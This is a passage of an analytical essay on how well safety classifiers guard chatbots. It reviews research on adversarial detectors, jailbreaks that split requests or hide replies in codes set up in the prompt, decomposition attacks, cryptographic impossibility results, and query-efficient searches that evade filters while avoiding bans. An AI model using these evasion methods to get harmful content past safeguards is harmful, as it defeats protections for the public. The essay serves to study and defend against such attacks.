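| Distance from the training images in the last inner layer | Worked on digits, not on photos | Succeeded on digits with 86% more change, which people begin to notice |
| Predictions that vary when parts of the network switch off at random | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on photos | Succeeded 98% of the time, with 80% more change on digits and about five times as much on photos |
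| Blurring the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of the weaker attacks | Succeeded with no more change |

Several detectors relied on real signs of an attack that were incidental to it. The detector that used minor components worked on digits because the border of a digit image is almost always blank and a careless attack leaves faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. The detector found no difference between normal and attacked photographs, which have no blank border.

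Random switching did best, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence they had not completely broken. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first attempt to evade it, and they succeeded only after redesigning the loss function ℓ. The least effective detectors used another neural network, and most output classifiers are also neural networks. Hiding the weights did not protect the detector with the extra label. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on half of the data and attacked it, and the resulting images fooled a version of the detector trained on the other half 98% of the time.

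These are old results about small networks and tiny pictures. The attacker could alter every pixel directly and, in the main tests, knew the detector's weights. A chatbot user has neither advantage against an output classifier. The specific numbers are therefore of little use for judging current systems, but the general pattern has lasted. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), later researchers broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference and all thirteen in a review of defences from 2018 to 2020. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models in 2025. Most of these were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) still recommends attacking a new detector directly, with the detector's score included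 in the attacker's objective, before believing that it works.

Automatic searches that needed little compute broke image defences far more effectively than any person could, but Nasr and colleagues describe such searches against language models as slow, computationally demanding and often worse than skilled people working by trial and error. Text is made of discrete words, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, so a search cannot rely on small edits to improve an attack steadily.

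### Why detection is not an easy way out

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the hope behind those ten detectors was largely mistaken. In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε of x. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must label every such version correctly.

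By the theorem, anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build from it a classifier robust at distance ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's. To prove this, suppose the classifier receives x̂, an altered version of x at most ε/2 away.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, that label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label. There is always at least one, because x itself is that close and the detector accepts it.
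3. Call the input that the search finds x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since x′ is within ε of x and the detector didn't reject it, its label is correct too.

Error-correcting codes work the same way, in that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search in step 2 is far too slow for the classifier to be practical when the detector is a neural network. But Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data and not, as far as anyone knows, by computing time. The construction needs no extra data, so a detector far more robust than the best classifiers would be a surprising breakthrough.

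Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough, though their papers didn't mention it. One paper claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 on the small colour photographs, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier achieved 30% at that size. Another paper claimed to detect most changes to handwritten digits up to a size larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with an 8. These claims usually arose because the designers had tested against fixed attacks and assumed the results held for all attacks.

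The theorem applies to text only loosely. It holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of words changed, but that number doesn't describe what attackers can do. Someone who wants harmful instructions can use a version that shares hardly a word with the original, while adding "never" to one step may make the same instructions useless. The attacker needs to preserve the meaning, and there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two meanings are, so "robust at ε" is not well defined for changes in meaning.

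Also, unlike Tramèr's detectors, which look for signs of tampering, output classifiers decide whether a reply is harmful, which is the classification problem itself. The theorem still gives a reason to doubt that adding an alarm for replies that look disguised would solve the problem. If text behaves at all like images, making that alarm robust would be about as hard as making the original classifier robust.

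### What a lower threshold costs

A developer can shrink the gaps by lowering the detector's threshold, but the detector will then block more harmless requests. In a popular product that receives, say, ten million harmless requests a day, even a small increase in the share wrongly blocked would affect many requests.

| Share of harmless requests blocked | Wrongly blocked per day | Where the rate comes from |
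|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4,400,000 | Anthropic's 2025 prototype |
| 1.74% | 174,000 | An improved version of the prototype |
| 1% | 100,000 | The rate at which Carlini and Wagner suggest comparing detectors |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | Anthropic's 2026 production system |

A false positive rate of 1%, which counts as strict in research on images, would wrongly block 100,000 of 10 million harmless requests a day. Lowering the rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would reduce wrongful blocks from 38,000 a day to 5,000. Even at 0.05%, if the service also received 100 harmful requests a day (an invented figure) and caught every one, about 98% of its blocks would fall on harmless requests.

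The two Anthropic figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The 0.05% is the share of all real traffic that the later system flagged, including harmful requests, though these are presumably too rare to make much difference. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design with newer thresholds and found that it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new design doesn't account for the whole improvement.

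The false positive rate is an average, so it hides differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic in general. This is to be expected, because the harmful replies with the lowest scores are the ones that most resemble legitimate chemistry, and a threshold low enough to catch them also blocks chemistry students. A company may accept that in one subject for a time, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, but it could hardly do so across a general product. Even with the prototype's 44% refusal rate, some testers still got detailed answers to several of the ten target questions, although Sharma and colleagues think lenient grading explains many of these.

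### Whether the gaps matter in practice

A classifier with gaps may still be secure enough if the gaps are too rare or too hard to find. In the sphere experiment, Gilmer and colleagues found errors near almost every point because they could calculate which direction to move in. Someone guessing at random would have found none in 20 million tries. A chatbot user who sees only the classifier's decisions is somewhere between the two, and paid testers took 30 hours to discover the one serious weakness they found in Anthropic's 2026 system.

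A single miss may also be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who lack expertise and need help with a long process, such as making a chemical weapon. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This illustration assumes that the steps are independent, which favors the defender, because a trick that works on one question often works on similar ones and the attacker can try again after a failure. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because one of these would remove the protection that a long process provides.

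Nasr and colleagues hold defences to a stricter standard. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't count one that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours. That is the right test of whether a defence is robust in principle. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the effort an attack takes also matters, and how much protection that gives depends on the attacker. Thirty hours of skilled work would put off most people who are merely curious, but not a well-funded group that wants a weapon. The protection is also much weaker if the person who finds the gap publishes it, because everyone else can then use it without repeating the work.

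## How a user influences a classifier through the model

An output classifier reads text written by the guarded model, not by the user, but the model writes largely what users ask for. A user can ask for a reply in French, as a table, in the style of a school textbook or without technical terms. Each of these requests changes the reply and may change its score, even if the user doesn't know that a classifier exists. Someone looking for a gap in the classifier can therefore have the model do the rewording that spammers had to do by hand.

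Developers can't remove the user's influence on the model's output without spoiling the product, because much of what people want from a chatbot is that it follows their instructions. But they can train the classifier on reworded text. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their training examples and applied known jailbreaking techniques to them, singly and in combination. At a fixed false positive rate, their classifiers generally caught more attacks when the training data covered more kinds of rewriting. This training teaches a classifier to recognise the same meaning in different words, so it helps only if the meaning can be recovered from the reply.

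### Two weaknesses in Anthropic's first classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two ways to evade Anthropic's earlier system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. In the first, attackers spread harmful content through a longer text in parts that each looked harmless, and the guarded model put the parts together. In the second, they got the model to write replies whose meaning depended on the prompt, so that a reply looked harmless on its own but the user knew how to interpret it.

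The second weakness limits every output classifier. Suppose two prompts, x₁ and x₂, produce the same reply y, which is harmless as an answer to x₁ and harmful as an answer to x₂. The classifier calculates C(y) from the reply alone, so it gives both exchanges the same score. It has to block the harmless exchange or let the harmful one through, and more training or a different threshold can't change this. But Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised replies can be understood without the prompt, and a good enough output classifier could catch those.

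Anthropic had foreseen part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a coded exchange or otherwise make the reply unintelligible to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. This protection fails if the attacker can hide the request from the input classifier, as the first weakness allowed. The output classifier can't compensate because it never sees the prompt. Anthropic attributes the weakness partly to judging prompts and replies separately, even though the attacks linked the two.

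### What disguise costs the attacker

Having to decode a scattered request and disguise the answer makes a model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, only slightly below the result under the first attack. Both attacks split up the request and disguised the reply, but neither used a disguise that depended on the prompt, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose when the second weakness is exploited.

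Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy,

where the accuracy under the jailbreak counts only questions that the model did not refuse. By this measure, the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 cost roughly 56% and 34%. Nikolić and colleagues wanted to avoid judging whether, say, a bomb design would work. They took harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, made models refuse them, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers anyway. The tax varied enormously between jailbreaks that were about equally good at preventing refusals. Some cost almost nothing, while others reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

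This variation worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less. More recent evidence from Anthropic supports this concern. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and general science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, using as much reasoning as it was allowed, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the disguised question, a problem that shrinks as models improve.

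Jailbreaks reduce performance more on work that needs reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40% on average. This loss may give some protection against someone who needs help with a long and difficult process, but one preliminary trial is weak evidence.

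Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so how much they reduce the model's accuracy matters less than how much the successful ones do. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology prompts and measured the share of exchanges that the classifier did not block. Some elaborate disguises evaded it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack evaded it 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the guarded model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions of that attack that evaded the classifier more often did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks causing a large loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe. All the models were Anthropic's, and the questions used to measure accuracy were harmless substitutes for dangerous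 ones, but Anthropic is unlikely to exaggerate the weakness of its own safeguards.

### Letting the classifier read the prompt

When replies depend on the prompt, the obvious remedy is to show the classifier both. A better input classifier could not replace the output classifier, because it is hard to predict from a prompt how a particular model will answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 exchanges with seven models, and at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. The study trained guard models to recognise harmful exchanges and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that rewards both catching harm and avoiding false alarms. They scored up to 0.885 when they could read the reply, and between 0.05 and 0.51 from the prompt alone. Guards trained on complete replies reached roughly 85% to 95% of their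 full score after reading about a third of the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues made their exchange classifier by giving their input classifier, a further-trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the reply as well as the prompt. They didn't train it specially for the new task. The system stores the classifier's earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again with each new batch of tokens. They expected that examining the prompt and reply together would help with both weaknesses. The guarded model often has to reassemble a scattered request in its reply, which makes the request easier to recognise. If the reply uses a disguise set up in the prompt, the classifier can use the prompt to interpret it.

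In human tests, the exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. Reading the prompt may not account for all of that improvement, because the old system also checked replies with a smaller, less capable model than the Haiku model used in the new one. The two systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Using the larger model on every reply increased the compute needed to run the classifiers by about 50%, but later designs more than reversed that increase.

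Letting the classifier read the prompt has another drawback, because a user can then influence the classifier directly by adding words that affect it and that the guarded model can ignore. Zhu and colleagues suggest something like this to explain why the most successful attack reduces the guarded model's capability so little. The attack acts on the classifier and leaves the question unchanged, so the guarded model can answer much as it normally would.

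The same danger exists for any guard model that reads untrusted text. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that misleading text got at least 93% of otherwise blocked items past each of five guard models. Extra training cut the success rate of anticipated kinds of attack on one guard from 75% to under 2%, but an automated search still got past that guard on 47 of 50 items.

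A classifier needs the prompt to know what a reply means, but everything in the prompt comes from the user it is supposed to guard against. Giving it the prompt therefore makes it less isolated from that user. The problem arises with ordinary claims as well as technical tricks. A user who says they teach toxicology may be telling the truth, and the same answer may be reasonable for a teacher and worrying for someone else. If the classifier gives weight to such claims, an attacker can make false ones, but if it ignores them, it loses some of the context the prompt was meant to provide.

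On balance, the exchange classifier seems the better choice, because training can make it harder to mislead, while an output classifier can't solve the problem of identical replies. A developer could also keep an output classifier alongside it as a second check that the user's words don't reach directly. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but tested only the exchange classifier.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

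An exchange classifier still reads only one conversation at a time. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a user can often get around any filter by asking for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations. For example, each part of a malicious program may have ordinary uses. The classifier then correctly judges each reply harmless, even when it reads the reply with its prompt, because the harm appears only when the user puts the parts together.

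The attack requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this is a serious limitation. In the extreme case, a user could ask for a forbidden text one letter at a time, but they would already need to know the text. So how much a user gains from separate answers depends on how much they already know. An expert who lacks a few details can use the attack more easily than a beginner who needs the whole plan.

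Some of the same researchers later measured what an attacker can gain, in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024). They used one language model as the attacker and a larger one as its source of information. Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, checked the larger model's prompts and replies. The target questions came from a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons, and the researchers kept only those that Llama Guard flagged when they were asked directly. The attacking model broke each question into less suspicious ones, collected the answers and used them to try to answer the original question.

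Let p₀ be the probability that the attacking model gave the correct option before the attack, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The researchers defined the leakage of forbidden information as

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the attack changed the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to changes that leave the attacker confident of that answer. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 100 times as much leakage.

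| Attacking model and subject | Leakage from separate questions (flags per attack) | Leakage from an automated jailbreak (flags per attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 (0.34) | 0.43 (1.15) |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 (0.30) | 0.32 (2.07) |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 (0.03) | 0.28 (0.13) |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.58) |

Asking separate questions extracted more information in every row and triggered the filter less often, in attacks that typically took six exchanges. The difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. The experiments used small attacking models, an older guard and exam questions, so the results are weak evidence of how far someone would get with a real weapon. They are better evidence that a test can miss a risk if it only checks whether any single reply was forbidden.

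Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful, because honest users need many of the same facts. One defence they analyse sometimes returns an empty reply, and does so more often when an answer could leak more. This protects against an attacker who can ask only a limited number of questions, but it also randomly withholds answers from honest users such as students. In their 2023 paper, they instead recommend two measures from computer security: controlling who can use a system and monitoring what each user does. These measures can take several conversations into account together, unlike a classifier that judges each exchange separately.

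### What the impossibility theorems prove

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues examined whether a filter that judges a reply by its meaning, without seeing the prompt, could work in principle. They assume that the guarded model can apply any reversible transformation of text that the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which one the user chose. They also assume that a harmful text is still harmful after a transformation if the user can undo it. Under these assumptions, the filter must allow every text or none.

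To prove this, suppose the filter forbids text b and allows text a. Some reversible transformation turns b into a. The user may have asked for that transformation, in which case a is b in disguise and the filter should forbid a too. This contradicts the assumption that it allows a.

The conclusion depends on a very strict standard, that a filter must forbid everything that might harm somebody. A user who could describe a transformation that turns exactly b into a would already have b. Real attackers have to choose a transformation before they know the answer, and its results may look strange enough for the filter to block. Glukhov and colleagues also say the theorem doesn't cover filters that consider the prompt and reply together, so it doesn't apply to exchange classifiers.

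Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved results that reach further. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind starts with two large prime numbers, p and q, and their product n = pq. The puzzle is to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring a number r again and again, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, someone who has n but not p and q must do the t squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. Someone who knows p and q can first replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short.

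For example, if p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000, then n = 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40. The remainder of 2^1,000,000 after division by 40 is 16, so the answer is 2¹⁶ mod 55 = 31. Calculating 2¹⁶ takes four squarings instead of a million. Anyone could find p and q with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

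In the proof of the theorem about prompts, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the answer to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices made in writing an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle, solve it and read the request, but a filter with much less time can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem about replies uses the same idea but needs different assumptions, which the final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) sets out in full.

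| | Theorem about prompts | Theorem about replies |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the reply |
| How much computing the filter has | Much less than the model | Possibly more than the model, but too little to work out the harm |
| What the proof constructs | A model that finds and obeys hidden requests | A model that hides harm in its replies, and a measure of harm that finds it |
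| What the filter cannot do | Tell harmful prompts from innocent ones | Tell harmful replies from innocent ones |

Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which is unproven but widely believed, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. The assumption that the filter has less computing power than the model is realistic, since companies choose guard models much smaller than the models they guard to save time and money. The theorems don't cover a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, because it isn't limited to text.

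The theorem about replies is less damaging to output classifiers than it sounds, because it covers only harm that nobody can recognise without a very long calculation, or without letting the reply have its effects in the world. Ball and colleagues say that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to judge. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers. Readable instructions for making a known poison are much closer to the easy case.

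The theorems prove that for some model M′, every filter of the stated kind fails. They do not prove that a given classifier C fails on the model M that a company runs. M′ has a special mode, built in for the proof, in which it searches prompts for hidden puzzles, and the first version of the paper acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorems also don't prove the broader conclusion in *Quanta Magazine*'s "Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes" (2025), that the results should hold for any safety system based on filters and that there will always be a way through.

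The final version answers that real models behave in surprisingly similar ways. Some evidence supports this. Researchers inspired by the theorem have got disguised requests past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots, and Zhu and colleagues found that capable models can follow disguised requests with little loss. But these are experimental results about particular systems, and a developer could respond to them with a better classifier. The theorems instead rule out a guarantee that an outside filter with limited computing power would make every model safe, regardless of its internals. Ball and colleagues reasonably infer that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. But a theorem about specially constructed models cannot establish their further conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

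The paper's experiments illustrate the difference between the failures its theorems describe and ordinary ones. They tested two open guard models on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through, and ShieldGemma, a smaller guard from Google, let 79% through. The prompts contained no puzzles, so these misses came from the guards' training rather than a lack of computing time. Disguising the prompts raised Llama Guard 2's miss rate to between 66% and 88%, which fits the idea that a weak filter can't decode what a stronger model can. ShieldGemma's miss rate ranged from 78% to 92%, so for some disguises it did about as badly as before.

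## What each block reveals, and what limiting attempts achieves

With decision-only access, an attacker learns at most one bit of information from each attempt. But if the classifier is fixed, its past verdicts remain valid, so the attacker can record them and use them all to choose the next attempt.

### Finding a boundary in ten queries

A spammer can use a few verdicts from a spam filter to find a change that gets an email blocked. Suppose the filter delivers one email and blocks another, and the spammer can turn the first into the second through 1,024 small changes made in a set order. At least one of those changes must flip the verdict from delivered to blocked. Checking the intermediate emails in order could take 1,023 queries (test messages sent to the filter). The spammer can instead start with the email halfway along. If the filter blocks it, there is a flip in the first half, and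 if the filter delivers it, there is one in the second half. That leaves 512 changes to search, and each further query halves the number. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten queries are enough to find a change that flips the verdict.

The spammer now has two emails that differ by one change and lie on opposite sides of the filter's boundary. A single word can change the verdict on an email this close to the boundary, so Lowd and Meek began their search for good words by finding such an email.

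All of this relies on the filter staying the same. If the operator replaces it after the fifth query, the first five verdicts came from a filter no longer in use, and the remaining stretch may not contain a point where the verdict changes. Chatbots are also harder to test because the guarded model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker may have to repeat a test several times before trusting the result.

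### Getting through by luck

An attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts can still get through by making a lot of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 63%.

| Attempts | One in 1,000 succeeds | One in 10,000 succeeds |
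|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

While the chance of evasion is small, allowing a tenth as many attempts protects about as well as making the classifier ten times harder to beat, and it is usually much cheaper. But the formula gives the same result whether one person makes 1,000 attempts or 1,000 people make one each, and a limit on each account does not prevent the second case.

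Real attempts aren't independent. A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a second try helps only if the text has changed, and slight variations on a bad idea tend to fail together. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of evasion for someone who repeats minor variations, but underestimates it for someone who learns from the verdicts.

### How many queries a search needs

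In a companion to their study of good words, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many verdicts an attacker needs to beat a filter at close to the lowest possible cost. They start from the message the attacker would most like to send, xᵃ, and give every other message x a cost,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i (for instance, whether a certain word appears) and aᵢ is how much the attacker minds changing it. A spammer would mind removing the product's name more than adding "Tuesday". The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter delivers. Lowd and Meek count an attack as efficient if the number of queries is polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

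They proved that an attacker can efficiently evade filters that add up weights. If the features can take any value, the attacker can estimate every weight with searches like the one above, then change only the feature that lowers the score most for its cost. This can bring the attack's cost as close to the minimum as the attacker likes.

Features that are simply present or absent, like words in an email, are harder to learn about. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the original. The attacker starts with any message the filter delivers, then keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still delivers the result. When no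 such step works, the message is within that limit. If a deliverable message had fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would be worth more than the two least useful ones in the current message combined, so another swap would have worked.

Lowd and Meek tried this on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on the same Hotmail data as their other study. The figures are medians from 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

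| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Changes in the final message | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

In more than half of the runs, the final message's cost was at most 17% above the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above. These figures exclude the runs in which the search could not start, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. The slowest run took about 6.5 million queries. The same paper describes a filter that delivers only two possible messages. No search can solve this case quickly, because an attacker who has one message can find the other only by guessing. Nobody could use such a filter, but it shows that verdicts help an attacker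 only when the filter's decisions follow some pattern.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the result to filters with curved boundaries in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). They assume that either the blocked messages or the delivered ones form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Learning the whole boundary of such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding a message that gets through and is nearly as close as possible to the one the attacker wants to send takes only a polynomial number, because the attacker doesn't need to learn the rest of the boundary.

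The argument is simplest when the blocked region is the convex one. With D features, the messages that cost at most C form a diamond-like shape with 2D corners, and each corner changes just one feature. The attacker tests the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity means that it also blocks everything between them, so any way past must cost more than C. If the filter delivers one, the attacker has a way past that costs C. Both outcomes narrow the range in which the lowest cost can lie. If the highest possible value is G times the lowest at the start, and the attacker will accept a cost up to a fraction ε above the minimum, the search takes

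⌈log₂(log₂ G ÷ log₂(1 + ε))⌉

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. With G = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, that is seven rounds. For 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries, so 14,000 are enough for the whole search.

These theorems don't establish how many attempts it takes to beat an output classifier. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them, but a chatbot user can submit only a prompt that leads to a reply, not the reply itself. There is also no reason to expect the replies that a neural network blocks to form a convex region. The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments, mostly on images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the first decision-only attack on an image classifier needed over 100,000 queries per image, and that later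 attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

### When every attempt fails

A verdict is informative only if the attacker could not have predicted it. If an attempt has probability p of passing, the average information in its verdict is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An attacker learns one bit on average from the verdict on an attempt with even odds of success, but only about 0.011 bits when the odds are one in a thousand. The attacker would need nearly 90 verdicts on such unlikely attempts to learn as much as from one with even odds.

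A search against a good classifier stalls when it blocks every attempt, because the attacker cannot tell which attempt to build on. An attacker who could see the classifier's scores would notice a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 and continue in that direction, but with decisions alone, both attempts look the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes this in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) as the core difficulty of attacking such classifiers. This difficulty is probably the best reason to think that a strong classifier with hidden scores is much safer than the spam filters were.

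Attackers can overcome this difficulty. In February 2026, AISI announced that an automated search had beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with access only to their decisions, using about 660,000 queries and $330.

AISI's caveats limit what this result shows. The testers used accounts that were exempt from bans. Developing the search took them months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. AISI also notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may be able to make fewer queries. The search worked against classifiers that read prompts, which attackers write themselves, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers that read only replies. It does show that limiting attackers to the classifier's verdicts is no longer a sufficient defense on its own.

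### Making blocked attempts expensive

At 2,000 queries per dollar, the price of a query was no obstacle either, but a ban might have been. If a company closes accounts that its classifiers block too often, each block brings the attacker closer to losing the account, and a search that depends on being blocked many times may not be worth running.

Debenedetti and colleagues put this into a formula. Researchers had usually judged an attack by its total number of queries, but someone who uploads holiday photographs to a social network attracts no attention, while someone whose pictures the filter keeps rejecting may lose the account. They therefore measure

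cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_blocked × c_blocked,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_blocked is the number that the classifier blocked, and c_blocked is much larger than c₀. By this measure, the existing attacks on image classifiers were clumsy. The classifier blocked between 50% and 84% of their queries.

An attacker can reduce the number of blocks by making more queries. In the spam example, halving the distance each time takes ten queries, and the filter blocks about five of them. The spammer could instead start from the delivered email and move one step at a time, stopping at the first block. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. A spammer who can accept two blocks can finish sooner by moving 32 steps at a time until the first block, then returning to the last email that was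 delivered and moving one step at a time from there.

| Search over 1,024 steps | Queries | Blocks | Information gained per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | About 5 | About 2 bits |
| One step at a time | Up to 1,023 | At most 1 | At least 10 bits |
| Groups of 32, then single steps | Up to 62 | At most 2 | At least 5 bits |

Each search finds the same boundary, so a block can reveal very different amounts depending on how the attacker arranges the queries around it.

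Debenedetti and colleagues tested the patient attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. For a typical image, the ordinary attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector blocked 172, while the patient version needed 311, of which it blocked 79. The detector's owner did not ban anyone, so the researchers used Meta's published rules, under which seven violations bring a one-day restriction, to estimate how many accounts an attacker would need. At seven blocks per account, the ordinary attack would use 25 accounts and the patient one 12. For another family of attacks, which look for smaller overall changes to an image, reducing the number of blocks took 350 to 1,420 times as many queries, which the researchers consider likely impractical.

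Patience therefore roughly halved the number of accounts, which hardly matters when the numbers are this small. Bans are a weak defence for a detector that can be evaded after 79 blocks, but they could be decisive for a classifier that can be evaded only after a very large number. If Constitutional Classifiers had blocked half of the 660,000 queries and Anthropic had closed each account after ten blocks (the half and the ten are invented), the search would have used up 33,000 accounts. At more than a cent each, those accounts would have cost the attacker more than the queries, which cost $330. Bans and good classifiers therefore reinforce each other, because a better classifier makes the attacker incur more blocks and bans make each block more expensive.

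Limiting how fast users can send queries, whether or not the queries are blocked, works less well. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 18 years to send 660,000, but 100 accounts would need only 66 days. A limit that low would also be impractical for business customers, whose programs send requests automatically. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. Sending 660,000 at that rate would take about six hours.

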